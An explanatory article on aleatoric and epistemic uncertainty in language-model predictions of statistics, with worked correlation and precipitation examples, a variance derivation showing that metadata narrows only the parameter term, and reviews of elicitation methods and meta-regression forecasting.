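# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty when language models predict statistics

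## What can a model be unsure of when it predicts a statistic?

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Both arise when a large language model estimates a statistic it has not seen, such as a disease rate, an average wage or the correlation between two columns of a table. Any finite sample varies by chance, so even a perfectly informed estimate will usually miss the sample's figure by some margin. The model may also know too little about the population, what the variables mean or how they were measured. These two kinds of error differ in size and have different remedies, and a single "plus or minus" may not show which of them the model has reported.

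### Two column names and a number

A table might have one row per weather station and two columns, altitude and precipitation. A model that sees the column names but none of the rows must predict the correlation between the columns. *Can Deep Neural Networks Predict Data Correlations from Column Names?* (2021) introduced a simpler version of this task, in which a language model only had to decide whether two columns correlate. The purpose was to improve database query planning, where software has to estimate how many rows a query will return and can estimate better if it knows which columns correlate. Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, had the model predict the correlation's value. They wanted to rank thousands of machine-found correlations by how surprising each one is, so they needed a stand-in for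 what an expert would expect. In the altitude example, which is theirs, they suppose the correlation might be 0.7 in the United States and 0.6 in Germany.

The number in question is Pearson's correlation coefficient. For n stations with altitudes x₁ … xₙ and precipitation y₁ … yₙ, it is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the column averages. It equals 1 when all the points lie on a rising straight line and −1 when they lie on a falling one. Near 0, a straight line is no help in guessing one column from the other.

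The stations in the table are a sample from a population, say every place in the country where a station could stand. The correlation across that population is a *parameter*, ρ, which is fixed but unknown. The correlation computed from the table is a *sample statistic*, r. Another 100 stations would give a different r, but ρ would stay the same. This variation in r between samples is called *sampling variability*, and the *standard error* is the standard deviation of r over repeated samples.

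When the true correlation is zero and the data follow bell curves, the standard error of r is 1/√(n − 1). Gong and Castro Fernandez calculate this as about 0.1 for 100 rows. Stronger correlations vary less from sample to sample. A textbook approximation of the standard error is (1 − ρ²)/√(n − 1), which gives about 0.058 for ρ = 0.65 and 100 stations. Someone who knew that ρ was exactly 0.65 could expect r to fall between 0.54 and 0.76 in about 95% of such samples.

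A model that has only two column names does not know ρ, but it can have a *prior*, a probability distribution for ρ before it sees any data. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior centres on 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Then a 95% *credible interval*, a range that contains ρ with 95% probability given what the model knows, runs from about 0.45 to 0.85.

Predicting the r in the table takes a wider range. A *predictive interval* has to allow for not knowing ρ and for the luck of the sample as well. The squares of the two spreads add, by a rule called the law of total variance, so the combined standard deviation is √(0.10² + 0.058²), or 0.116, and the interval runs from 0.42 to 0.88. With only 20 stations it stretches to 0.32–0.98. With 10,000 stations the standard error drops to 0.006, and the predictive interval is the same as the credible interval to two decimals. A huge table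 removes the luck and leaves the ignorance where it was. (All of this treats the curves as normal, which is rough so close to the upper limit of 1.)

Papers on language models often use these names loosely. Many of the intervals they call *confidence intervals* are not, strictly, because a confidence interval is computed from a sample and a model that has seen no rows has no sample. Gong and Castro Fernandez call their intervals credible intervals but check them against the r they observed in real tables, which makes them predictive intervals in the sense above.

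It takes many predictions to check whether a model's 95% intervals are accurate. *Coverage* is the share of intervals that contain the true value, so over 1,000 column pairs, about 950 of the 95% intervals should contain it. A model is *calibrated* if its coverage matches the stated level at every level, so half of its 50% intervals should also contain the true value. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) had several models put 99% intervals around estimates of unfamiliar quantities, and on average the intervals contained the true value 65% of the time.

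Calibration alone is easy to achieve, though. A forecaster who ignores the column names and treats every correlation from −1 to 1 as equally likely will give a 95% interval of −0.95 to 0.95 for every pair. That interval contained 92.3% of the observed correlations in the 2,096 real column pairs that Gong and Castro Fernandez collected. It is close to calibrated but useless, so coverage should be reported together with interval width.

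### Three targets behind one question

"What is the correlation between altitude and precipitation?" can be a question about the population correlation ρ or the sample correlation r in one table, but not about a single station, because a correlation describes a group. People often want to know about an individual case, though, such as how much rain falls at one station. The precipitation column lets us compare all three targets (population, table and station) in the same unit. Suppose annual precipitation varies between stations with a standard deviation of 300 mm, and the model's prior for the national average centres on 800 mm with a standard deviation of 50 mm.

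| Target | Question | What spreads the answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population parameter | What is the average over the whole country? | Not knowing the average (50 mm) | 702–898 mm |
| Sample statistic | What is the average of the 100 stations in this table? | Not knowing the average (50 mm) and the standard error (300/√100 = 30 mm) | 686–914 mm |
| One individual | How much falls at one station picked at random? | Not knowing the average (50 mm) and variation between stations (300 mm) | 204–1,396 mm |

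"800 mm, give or take 100" is a reasonable range for the national average, slightly too narrow for the table's average and far too narrow for a single station. If the model learned the national average exactly, the range for that average would shrink to zero, but the range for a single station would narrow only slightly, from ±596 mm to ±588 mm. Adding rows to the table would narrow only the range for the table's average.

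Given the station's altitude, a straight-line forecast with ρ = 0.65 cuts the variation between stations from 300 mm to 300 × √(1 − 0.65²), or 228 mm. Even somebody who knows the line perfectly still faces a range of about ±447 mm around the forecast for any one station.

Scientists often confuse these widths. The standard deviation describes how much individual values differ, while the standard error describes how precisely a sample estimates an average. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* warns that with large samples the standard error is tiny, however much individuals vary. According to *The Standard Error/Standard Deviation Mix-Up*, reporting one in place of the other appears common across several disciplines, and an earlier review listed it among the 20 most common mistakes in biomedical research. Language models learn from that literature, so a "±" in their answers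 could plausibly reflect the same confusion.

### Chance and missing knowledge

The University of Dundee's *Types of uncertainty* defines aleatoric (or aleatory) uncertainty as uncertainty due to variation, and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first with a fair coin, whose next toss can't be learned from any amount of training data, and the second with the seventh decimal of the square root of 2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered that the digit is 6. The correct digit is always 5, so the error came from a lack of knowledge and not from chance.

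For a predicted statistic, the definitions become narrower. Aleatoric uncertainty is the sampling variability around a fixed parameter, which is 0.058 in the correlation example. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the parameter itself, which is 0.10 in that example. The single weather station also fits these definitions, as a sample of size one with a standard error equal to the full 300 mm. Gong and Castro Fernandez make the same distinction. If the model cannot determine whether the table comes from the United States or Germany, it cannot determine whether the true correlation is 0.7 or 0.6, and that uncertainty would remain even if the table had a million rows.

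The distinction is much older than machine learning. The philosopher Ian Hacking traced it in *The Emergence of Probability* (1975), and the chapter *Duality* (2006), from a later edition, dates the birth of probability to the decade around 1660. In that decade, Pascal applied probability to the existence of God and the London merchant John Graunt drew statistical inferences from mortality records. Suárez's *Philosophy of Probability and Statistical Modelling* summarises Hacking's finding that "probability" has ever since meant both a degree of belief and an objective chance, a duality Hacking called "Janus-faced".

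Understanding Uncertainty's *Two faces of probability* illustrates chance with a die before it is thrown, and degree of belief with the same die lying under a cover. It also retells Laplace's puzzle about a coin that is biased in an unknown direction. The probability of heads is ½ as a degree of belief, because we have no reason to favour either side, but it can't be ½ as a chance, because the coin is biased. These answers are consistent in statistical terms, because the coin's chance of heads is a parameter whose prior has one lump above ½ and one below, and the best forecast for the next toss averages over both.

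The column task resembles the covered die because the table already exists and its r will not change. For the model, even the effect of chance in sampling is now just something it doesn't know. Calling that part aleatoric is a convention based on where the spread came from, and people have disputed it. Everyday English distinguishes the two kinds of uncertainty. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) list "sure" and "confident" as markers of epistemic uncertainty, and "chance" and "probability" as markers of aleatory uncertainty, so the prompts "how sure are you?" and "what are the chances?" may not mean the same thing.

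### Getting a distribution out of a model

A language model writes in *tokens*, short pieces of text such as a word, a minus sign or a couple of digits. At each step it computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Researchers who want a distribution rather than a single guess have obtained one from different points in this process.

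Researchers can ask a model to describe a distribution in its answer. In one version of the experiment by Gong and Castro Fernandez, the prompt gives the two column names with a description of each and of the table, and requests a coefficient and a standard deviation "as a measure of uncertainty". The researchers use these two numbers to define a bell curve, cut off at −1 and 1. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) instead requested 95% credible intervals for health, personality and labour-market figures. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) had models write out a percentage for every answer option of a survey question. This method takes one call and works with any provider, but the stated spread is generated text and may not match the model's internal probabilities. The request can also be ambiguous, because the term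 "standard deviation" doesn't specify which quantity varies.

Token probabilities are another source of evidence about a model's uncertainty. In Gong and Castro Fernandez's method, the prompt asks for the coefficient alone, in a fixed template. Their program reads the most probable tokens at each position of the number: a sign, a digit, the decimal point, then an ending such as 69, 60 or 70. It combines these tokens into every valid number between −1 and 1 and multiplies the probabilities of each number's tokens. It then merges spellings such as "0.65" and ".65" and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The result is a set of spikes, which the researchers smooth by replacing each spike with a bell curve of standard deviation 0.4, a width they chose by testing on 300 correlations kept apart from the evaluation.

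Most of the curve's width comes from the tuning, which turns spikes with a standard deviation of 0.1 into a curve with a standard deviation of about 0.41 (before the cut at −1 and 1), so the model's own uncertainty has little effect on the width. The multiplication is also exact only for numbers that match the written answer up to the last token. If the model had begun with a minus sign, its later probabilities would have been different, and a single pass does not reveal them. Getting exact probabilities for every number would take many more passes. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), which needed probabilities for 300 airports, estimates 300 to 900 passes through the model per distribution, and notes that most providers release the probabilities of only a few top tokens.

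The remaining option is to ask the same question many times and plot the answers. This is slow because numbers span several tokens. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) drew 100 continuations for each series of numbers they gave Llama-2-7B. They then trained a small program to predict the median and spread of those draws from the model's internal activity. Its predictions were accurate enough that one pass could replace the draws. However, the spread of the model's answers doesn't measure how far they are from the truth.

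With the sampling settings at neutral, the token probabilities and the repeated answers describe one and the same distribution, read exactly in one case and estimated from draws in the other. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) shows this for a simulated market, in which a model chose between brands of nappies 1,000 times at a given price. The average market share came out nearly identical either way, and the sampled choices scattered far more around it. (For a model that reasons at length before it answers, the match is looser, because the probabilities at the final number depend on the reasoning that happened to precede it.)

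Distributions stated in words can differ greatly from both. In the airport study, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between stated and sampled distributions was above 0.6, where 0 means the two are identical.

### Decoding randomness

A model's answers to a repeated question vary because of *decoding randomness*. The software draws each token at random, and different draws give different answers. This variation looks much like the variation between repeated samples, but it has a different source, so it can mislead as a gauge of uncertainty. A setting called *temperature* controls how much the answers vary. The software divides every logit by the temperature before it computes the probabilities. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) shows that a temperature near zero makes the top token certain, and a very high one makes all tokens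 equally likely.

Suppose that at temperature 1 a model answers 0.7 with a probability of 80% and 0.6 with a probability of 20%. The standard deviation of its repeated answers is 0.040. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so 4:1 becomes 16:1 and the standard deviation falls to 0.024. At temperature 2 the odds are 2:1 and the standard deviation is 0.047. At temperature 0 the model always answers 0.7, so the standard deviation is zero. Changing the temperature doesn't change what the network has learned about mountains and rain. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) treats changing the temperature as, in effect, switching to a different language model.

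*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) treats decoding randomness as a separate category from ambiguous questions and gaps in knowledge. Its examples show that consistent answers can be wrong, and that varying answers don't necessarily mean the model lacks the knowledge. Google's Gemma 3 27B consistently named *The Gangster* as Walter Matthau's first film, but the answer in the test set is *The Kentuckian*. Asked who voiced Gomez in the Addams Family cartoon, the same model was always right when the software chose the most likely token at each step, and sometimes wrong when it sampled tokens at random.

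*Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) argues that the scatter in random draws is still useful because it reveals alternatives to which the model gives substantial weight, provided the temperature is neither so low that every answer is the same nor so high that the answers are mostly noise. This argument requires the probabilities to reflect what the model knows, and in models trained to follow instructions they often do not. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to output A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It wrote A in all 200 separate calls, yet when asked to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave 70 and 30. On some of their targets, the leading answer was more than a million times as probable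 as the runner-up. Producing a 70/30 split from those odds would require a temperature near 17, but the provider allows at most 2. In three model families, the versions without instruction training came closer to the target, though they were not reliable either.

Other tests have given similar results. Meister and colleagues found that models' token probabilities for a biased coin were badly off even though the prompt stated the bias, while the same models could describe the coin well. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that models built to reason step by step (Gemini, Qwen3 and OLMo-3) also favour certain values when they should draw evenly. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that, across nine tasks about human behaviour, distributions stated in words tend to be more accurate than those built from repeated answers.

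Most of these experiments prompt for varied answers, whereas the column task prompts for a single correlation. If anything, this difference makes the scatter harder to interpret. A forecaster whose best guess is 0.65 should give 0.65 every time, however unsure they are, so if a model does the same, its answers don't reveal the width of its prior. The scatter doesn't measure sampling variability either. The standard error of r falls from 0.13 for a table of 20 stations to 0.006 for one of 10,000, but if the prompt omits the number of rows, the model's repeated answers scatter equally for both tables.

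## Why does metadata reduce only one of the two uncertainties?

A model can better predict the correlation r in a table of weather stations if it knows which country the stations are in, which years the records cover and whether "precipitation" includes snow. These metadata describe the dataset without giving its values, and they help by narrowing down the true correlation in the population. They don't normally reduce the uncertainty from random sampling, because a description of Germany fits every sample of 100 German stations equally well, including samples in which r happens to be high.

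A short proof of this observation uses the law of total variance, which combined the two spreads in the altitude example. The proof depends on one main assumption, which fails in several of the exceptions to the rule.

### The derivation

Write θ (theta) for the parameter and Y for the sample statistic. In the running example θ is the true correlation ρ and Y is the table's r, but they could equally be a national disease rate and the rate in one survey. The law is

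Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ])

where Var stands for variance (the square of the standard deviation), E for an average, and the vertical bar for "given".

Var(Y | θ) is the variance of the statistic from sample to sample when the parameter θ is fixed, which is the standard error squared. This variance can depend on θ, so the E in front averages it over the prior. The result is the aleatoric part, called the *sampling term* here.

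The other half is the variance of E[Y | θ], the average of the statistic over repeated samples from a population with a given θ. For a sample mean, that average is θ itself. For r, it is very nearly ρ, falling short by about 0.002 with 100 rows and ρ = 0.65. The variance of this average is therefore the spread of the prior. This is the *parameter term*, the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

The two terms add because the two sources of forecast error are uncorrelated. If m stands for E[Y | θ], the error Y − E[Y] is the sum of luck, Y − m, and ignorance, m − E[Y]. The squared error is therefore the square of the luck, plus the square of the ignorance, plus twice their product. For any given θ, the ignorance is fixed and the luck averages to zero across samples, so the product also averages to zero and only the squares remain.

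Now suppose the model receives some metadata, M. The same law holds with everything conditional on M:

Var(Y | M) = E[Var(Y | θ, M) | M] + Var(E[Y | θ, M] | M)

This is where the assumption comes in: M has a bearing on the sample only through θ. Somebody who already knew the true correlation would learn nothing more about r from hearing that the stations are German. If so, M can be dropped wherever it stands next to θ:

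Var(Y | M) = E[Var(Y | θ) | M] + Var(m | M)

Metadata now affects only the weight that the model gives to each possible value of θ.

One particular M could still move either term up or down, so the last step is to average over all the metadata the model might have received. For the sampling term, averaging within each M and then across the Ms gives the plain average, E[Var(Y | θ)], which is where it started. For the parameter term, the law of total variance applies a second time, to m:

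E[Var(m | M)] = Var(m) − Var(E[m | M])

The amount after the minus sign is a variance, so it can't be negative and the parameter term can't rise. It measures how much the model's best guess would differ from one possible M to another, so it also shows which metadata is worth having. If the best guess would be 0.65 whatever the description said, the description doesn't narrow the forecast on average.

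The two-country example from Gong and Castro Fernandez shows why the rule holds only on average. Suppose the correlation is exactly 0.7 in the United States and 0.6 in Germany, and a model uses these values but assigns each country a probability of one half. The parameter term is 0.05², or 0.0025. For 100 stations, the standard error is about 0.051 at a correlation of 0.7 and 0.064 at 0.6, so the average sampling variance is 0.0034. Adding the two variances gives the forecast a standard deviation of 0.077.

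Once the model learns the country, the variance of 0.0025 that came from not knowing it disappears, and the standard deviation falls to 0.051 for the United States or 0.064 for Germany. The sampling variance also changes, to 0.0026 for the United States or 0.0041 for Germany, because strong correlations vary less between samples. The average of these two variances is still 0.0034.

### How far metadata can narrow the forecast

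This rough calculation uses the sampling variance near zero correlation, 1/(n − 1). With 100 rows, the variance is 1/99, or 0.0101, and the standard error is 0.10. If the column names alone leave the model with a standard deviation of 0.4 for θ, the total standard deviation is √(0.16 + 0.0101), or 0.41. Metadata that cuts the 0.4 to 0.2 reduces the total to √(0.04 + 0.0101), or 0.22. Perfect knowledge of θ would still leave 0.10, or 0.01 with 10,000 rows.

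| Rows in the table | Total when the SD for θ is 0.4 | Total when it is 0.2 | Total when θ is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The variances of the two uncertainties add, so the larger spread dominates the total. When the epistemic standard deviation is 0.4, sampling variation in 100 rows accounts for only 6% of the total variance, and a model that ignored it would predict almost the same spread. At 0.2, the share rises to 20%.

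Metadata therefore has diminishing returns. Halving the model's epistemic uncertainty from 0.4 to 0.2 narrows the forecast by 46%, halving it again to 0.1 narrows it by 37%, and a third halving narrows it by 21%. In a table of 20 rows, the total uncertainty would stay at or above 0.23 however much the model read about the population.

(The value near zero is a simplification, since a prior with a standard deviation of 0.4 includes many strong correlations. Averaging the standard error formula over a bell-shaped prior centred on zero gives a sampling spread of about 0.09 instead of 0.10, and the total is still 0.41.)

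### Where the rule gives way

Sample size is metadata that bears directly on r, but it reveals how large the sampling term is without shrinking it. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to a table having 20 rows or 10,000. The average sampling variance is 0.026, a standard deviation of 0.16. Once the model is given the row count, the standard deviation becomes 0.23 for 20 rows or 0.01 for 10,000. The table itself hasn't changed, and the average of the two possible variances is still 0.026.

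Unlike metadata, additional rows reduce sampling error, but they also create a new table for the model to predict. Details of the sampling design affect the forecast much as the row count does. If the stations cluster in a few valleys, r will usually be less stable than if the same number were scattered at random, so a model that learns about the clustering should widen its forecast.

Even metadata that acts only through θ can widen the distribution in a particular case. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) define the reduction in uncertainty as the uncertainty before new data minus the uncertainty after it. They note that this reduction can be negative. They work with its expected value because the reduction depends on what the new data turn out to be.

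Suppose that nine tables in ten come from ordinary terrain, where the model's prior for the correlation θ centres on 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The tenth comes from a rain shadow, the dry side of a mountain range, where the prior centres on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.40. Without information about the terrain, the standard deviation for θ is 0.25. A note that the stations lie in a rain shadow raises it to 0.40. This increase is correct, because the earlier prior gave most of its weight to ordinary terrain, which doesn't apply to these stations. The more common note, "ordinary terrain", lowers the standard deviation to 0.10, and on average the variance falls from 0.063 to 0.025.

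Similarly, more detail can make a particular yes-or-no outcome harder to predict, even though it reduces the unpredictable part on average. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, gives the example of predicting whether a property will sell. Learning that a property is a Park Avenue penthouse may move its probability of sale closer to 50%, where the outcome is hardest to predict. The variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of sale, so a move from 10% to 50% would raise it from 0.09 to 0.25.

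All these averages use the model's own probabilities. The proof applies to a forecaster that updates by Bayes' rule. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that real machine-learning methods may update differently and that a model's beliefs need not match reality. A model with mistaken beliefs about Germany could narrow its distribution after reading "Germany" and end up further from the truth.

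Information about which rows ended up in the sample breaks the assumption and does reduce sampling error. Suppose the documentation gives the average altitude of the 100 stations in the table. Anyone who knows the national average altitude can then see whether high stations are overrepresented in the sample. In the earlier precipitation example, the standard error of the table's average was 30 mm. If altitude and precipitation have a correlation of 0.65 and a known straight-line relationship, knowing the stations' average altitude reduces the standard error to 23 mm.

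A partial result has the same effect. If the true correlation is zero and we learn the r of the first 50 rows, the only remaining randomness comes from the other 50, and the sampling spread for the full table falls from 0.10 to about 0.07.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an extreme case in which an observation turns aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. Two fair coins are tossed, and each is scored 0 or 1. The task is to predict one coin, and θ is the other. Because the coins are independent, knowing θ doesn't help, and the sampling term accounts for the whole variance of 0.25.

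Now a sensor reports whether the coins match. The prediction does not improve, because the target is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. But anyone who learned θ could now work out the target, so the whole 0.25 moves to the parameter term. For the weather table, the equivalent would be a note from the data's curator saying that this sample overstates the national correlation by exactly 0.1. The sampling term would then fall to zero, leaving only ρ unknown.

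Finally, the sampling error in an existing table is already fixed, like a die that has been rolled but is still covered, and anyone who has the file can compute r. Calling the sampling term irreducible means only that descriptions of the population won't reduce it.

Opening the file removes all uncertainty about r, whether it came from luck or ignorance, but only some of the uncertainty about ρ. With 100 rows, a prior standard deviation of 0.4 for ρ shrinks to just under 0.10, which is roughly the standard error of an estimate from the table.

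### Does the division belong to the world or to the model?

Anyone with the file can look r up, so "aleatoric" may describe only the forecaster's lack of access, not the weather stations. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) discuss this question in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, for engineers who assess the risk of structural failure. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. The label then depends on who is doing the analysis and what they could do next.

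"Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?" concludes that the choice does matter, because epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on each other, and an analyst who mislabels it may miss the dependence. The correlation example shows how large the effect can be.

Suppose a model forecasts r for ten tables of 100 rows each from the same population, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for θ and 0.22 for each table's r. Its forecast for the average of the ten r values should have a standard deviation of 0.20, because only the sampling error averages out. If the model is wrong about θ, it is wrong about all ten tables in the same direction. An analyst who treated all the uncertainty as independent chance would expect a standard deviation of only 0.22/√10, or 0.07.

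Engineers also have to estimate the random part. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* uses the example of wind loads on a building. The wind varies by chance, but engineers have only historical records to estimate how much it varies, so that estimate is uncertain too. The 0.10 in the correlation example is also uncertain, because it depends on the true correlation, on the data following bell curves and on the rows being independent. A model given only two column names can't confirm any of these.

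In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) start from the more absolute definition, in which epistemic uncertainty is the part that additional information can reduce and aleatoric uncertainty is the part it can't. They then question what "reducible" means and call the definition "somewhat blurry".

In their example, two classes of data points overlap when a learner sees only one feature, so some points are unpredictable however many examples it studies. Adding a second feature separates the classes and removes the unpredictability. They conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty depend on the setting, meaning the inputs, outputs, candidate models and probability distribution that the analyst has chosen. They add that more features generally increase epistemic uncertainty, because the learner has a harder model to fit and needs more data.

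In the precipitation example too, the definition of θ determines how much of the same variation in rainfall counts as chance. If θ is the national average, the whole 300 mm spread between single stations is chance. If θ is the average at a given altitude, only 228 mm of spread is chance, and the other 195 mm comes from not knowing the altitude. (The spreads add as squares, so 228² + 195² ≈ 300².)

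This matters for metadata because the usual machine-learning setting swaps the terms epistemic and aleatoric. There, each table is one training example, with the column names as the input and r as the output. A model could train on unlimited examples and still be unable to tell an American table from a German one. The uncertainty from not knowing the country therefore counts as aleatoric, since more examples wouldn't reduce it, though an extra feature would.

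*JUCAL* states that more samples reduce epistemic uncertainty and more features per sample reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Some methods for language models also label missing context aleatoric. In the correlation task, metadata reduces epistemic uncertainty instead. The arithmetic is the same, but the labels differ because *JUCAL* defines epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about a general rule that links features to outcomes, whereas in the correlation task it is uncertainty about θ, a fact about the population behind one table. The country is evidence about that fact.

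*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, collects definitions from the literature, some of which contradict each other. Suppose a learner has narrowed a coin's chance of heads to two candidates, 0 and 1. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining candidates, because they make opposite predictions, but it is close to zero if it means how many candidates are left.

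The parameter term in the law of total variance measures disagreement among the possible chances. It is 0.25 for this learner and 0.083 for a learner who considers every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. Measuring uncertainty by disagreement is sensible for somebody who has to predict the next toss, but other measures are possible.

Another of their examples is a chatbot that can ask follow-up questions. It has only the conversation so far, so any remaining uncertainty looks irreducible. But the chatbot could ask, "Which country are these stations in?", and then the same uncertainty looks reducible. In the post's account of Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's view, the uncertainty is epistemic while the chatbot plans to keep asking and becomes aleatoric when it stops.

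The post recommends that anyone who uses the two words define exactly what they mean and which problem they want to solve. It doesn't propose abandoning the words. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) liken the dispute to the old disagreement between frequentist and Bayesian statisticians, since what counts as reducible depends on what counts as knowledge.

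A proposal from 2025 would settle the matter by widening the word "epistemic". Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, object that machine-learning researchers usually reserve the term for uncertainty about a network's internal weights. They would apply it to any uncertainty that an available experiment can reduce, where an experiment might be a clarifying question or a document search. For a prompt X, an answer Y and some additional context C, they measure the reducible part as

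H[P(Y | X)] − E[H[P(Y | X, C)]]

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and the average is over the contexts that might occur. If we replace entropy with variance and C with metadata, this is exactly the amount subtracted in the derivation. If the forecasts are bell curves, narrowing the correlation forecast from 0.41 to 0.22 reduces its entropy by 0.88 bits.

This definition suits a system that has to decide what to do next, because it assigns a value to each question the system could ask. It is less suitable for describing a forecast to other people, because users with different access to the file would label the same ±0.10 differently. Opening the file is also an experiment, so all the uncertainty about r would be epistemic for a user who can open it, while part of it would be aleatoric for a user who can't.

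Practical limits can also prevent a user from reducing epistemic uncertainty. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, define epistemic uncertainty as the share that further observations can reduce, and they count clarifying questions and their answers as observations. They note that if a user can collect only a certain number of samples, the uncertainty that remains is effectively irreducible. Likewise, if no description anyone could supply would bring the spread for θ below 0.2, the user cannot reduce it further, even though all of that spread comes from ignorance.

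Young proves that a common measure of epistemic uncertainty is incompatible with a common definition of it. The measure is the information that a hidden variable would give about the answer, and the definition is the uncertainty that more training data would remove. Young's counterexample has two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and a hidden bit. At input 0, the label is a fair coin toss independent of the bit. At input 1, the label equals the bit.

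If all the training data comes from input 0 and the question is about input 1, the uncertainty is entirely epistemic by the usual measure. More data from input 0 doesn't reduce it, but one example from input 1 removes it. If the label at input 1 is wrong 10% of the time, the epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.37 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) however much data comes from input 0. Ten examples from input 1 reduce it to 0.006 nats or less.

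Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind would remove and a part that only a different kind of data would remove. The missing country is a good candidate for the second part. A thousand more tables with only the columns "altitude" and "precipitation" would not show which country this table came from, but the word "Germany" would. Young argues that practitioners' software often relies on a stronger meaning of "epistemic" than "reducible by some data", even if practitioners would say that is all they ever meant. For example, some software collects more data of the same kind when epistemic uncertainty is high.

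The theorem about variances holds despite these objections, because it doesn't depend on the labels. If the statistic, the parameter and the available information are fixed, and the information bears on the statistic only through the parameter, then on average the information leaves the sampling term unchanged and can't increase the parameter term. The objections do disprove the broader claims that aleatoric uncertainty can never be reduced and that giving a model more data always reduces its epistemic uncertainty.

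The names are defensible for sampling in particular. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, most of the literature associates aleatoric uncertainty with repeating the same experiment. For a table of stations, that would clearly mean drawing another 100 stations.

The theorem requires care in choosing θ, which should describe the population actually sampled. That population may be much narrower than the one in the table's title. Suppose a table covers one unnamed region of Germany, and regional correlations scatter around the national figure of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If θ is the national correlation, Var(Y | θ) includes the regional scatter, so learning the region's name would reduce a term that metadata supposedly can't reduce. If θ is instead the correlation in the sampled region, the scatter counts as missing knowledge and the rule holds.

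### The same split in meta-regression

Statisticians who combine published studies already work with this division. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies of one question. A meta-regression also uses descriptions of the studies, called moderators, to explain why the results differ. Moderators, such as the participants' age or the experimental method, serve the same purpose as a table's metadata.

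Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, used both methods to forecast the results of replications. They designed the forecasts for studies that nobody has run yet, and tested them blind on two projects that were already complete. They assume that each study's estimate varies around that study's own true effect, with a variance that doesn't depend on the moderators once the true effect is given. This is the same assumption that the derivation made about M. One of their prediction intervals for a new study has the form

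forecast ± t × √(τ² + SE² + σ²)

where t is a multiplier, about 2 for a 95% interval when there is plenty of data. Here τ² is the variance in true effects that the moderators leave unexplained, SE² allows for error in the fitted forecast, and σ² is the sampling variance of the new study. Good moderators shrink τ². They have no effect on σ², which depends on matters such as how many participants the new study recruits.

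Suppose true effects differ between studies with a standard deviation of 0.30, and each study has a standard error of 0.20. Ignoring uncertainty in the estimated average effect, the forecast for a new study has a standard deviation of 0.36. Moderators that explain half the variance in true effects reduce the forecast's standard deviation to 0.29. Moderators that explain all of that variance reduce it to 0.20, and no further description of the study could reduce it more.

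Unlike a model given a single table, a meta-analysis can estimate τ from the studies themselves. Published results scatter more than their standard errors can account for, and the excess is the variation in true effects. Li and colleagues then multiply each estimate's distance from the average by √(τ² / (τ² + σ²)), which is 0.83 with these numbers and no moderators. This shrinks the observed scatter from 0.36 to 0.30, the scatter of the true effects.

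In the simulations, moderators improved the forecasts only when they explained some of the variation in true effects. They added little in the two completed projects, both run with infants by the ManyBabies consortium. ManyBabies 1 tested whether infants prefer the exaggerated speech that adults use with them. The infants' age and the experimental method predicted the size of the effect in the new data, but not in the earlier meta-analysis, so a forecast had no established pattern to use.

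ManyBabies 4 tested whether infants prefer characters who help others to characters who hinder them. All 37 laboratories followed the same protocol and showed the same videos, so most moderators had the same value everywhere and couldn't explain differences between sites. None of the forecasting models reached its stated coverage on this study, and Li and colleagues take this as a sign that unmeasured factors affected the results.

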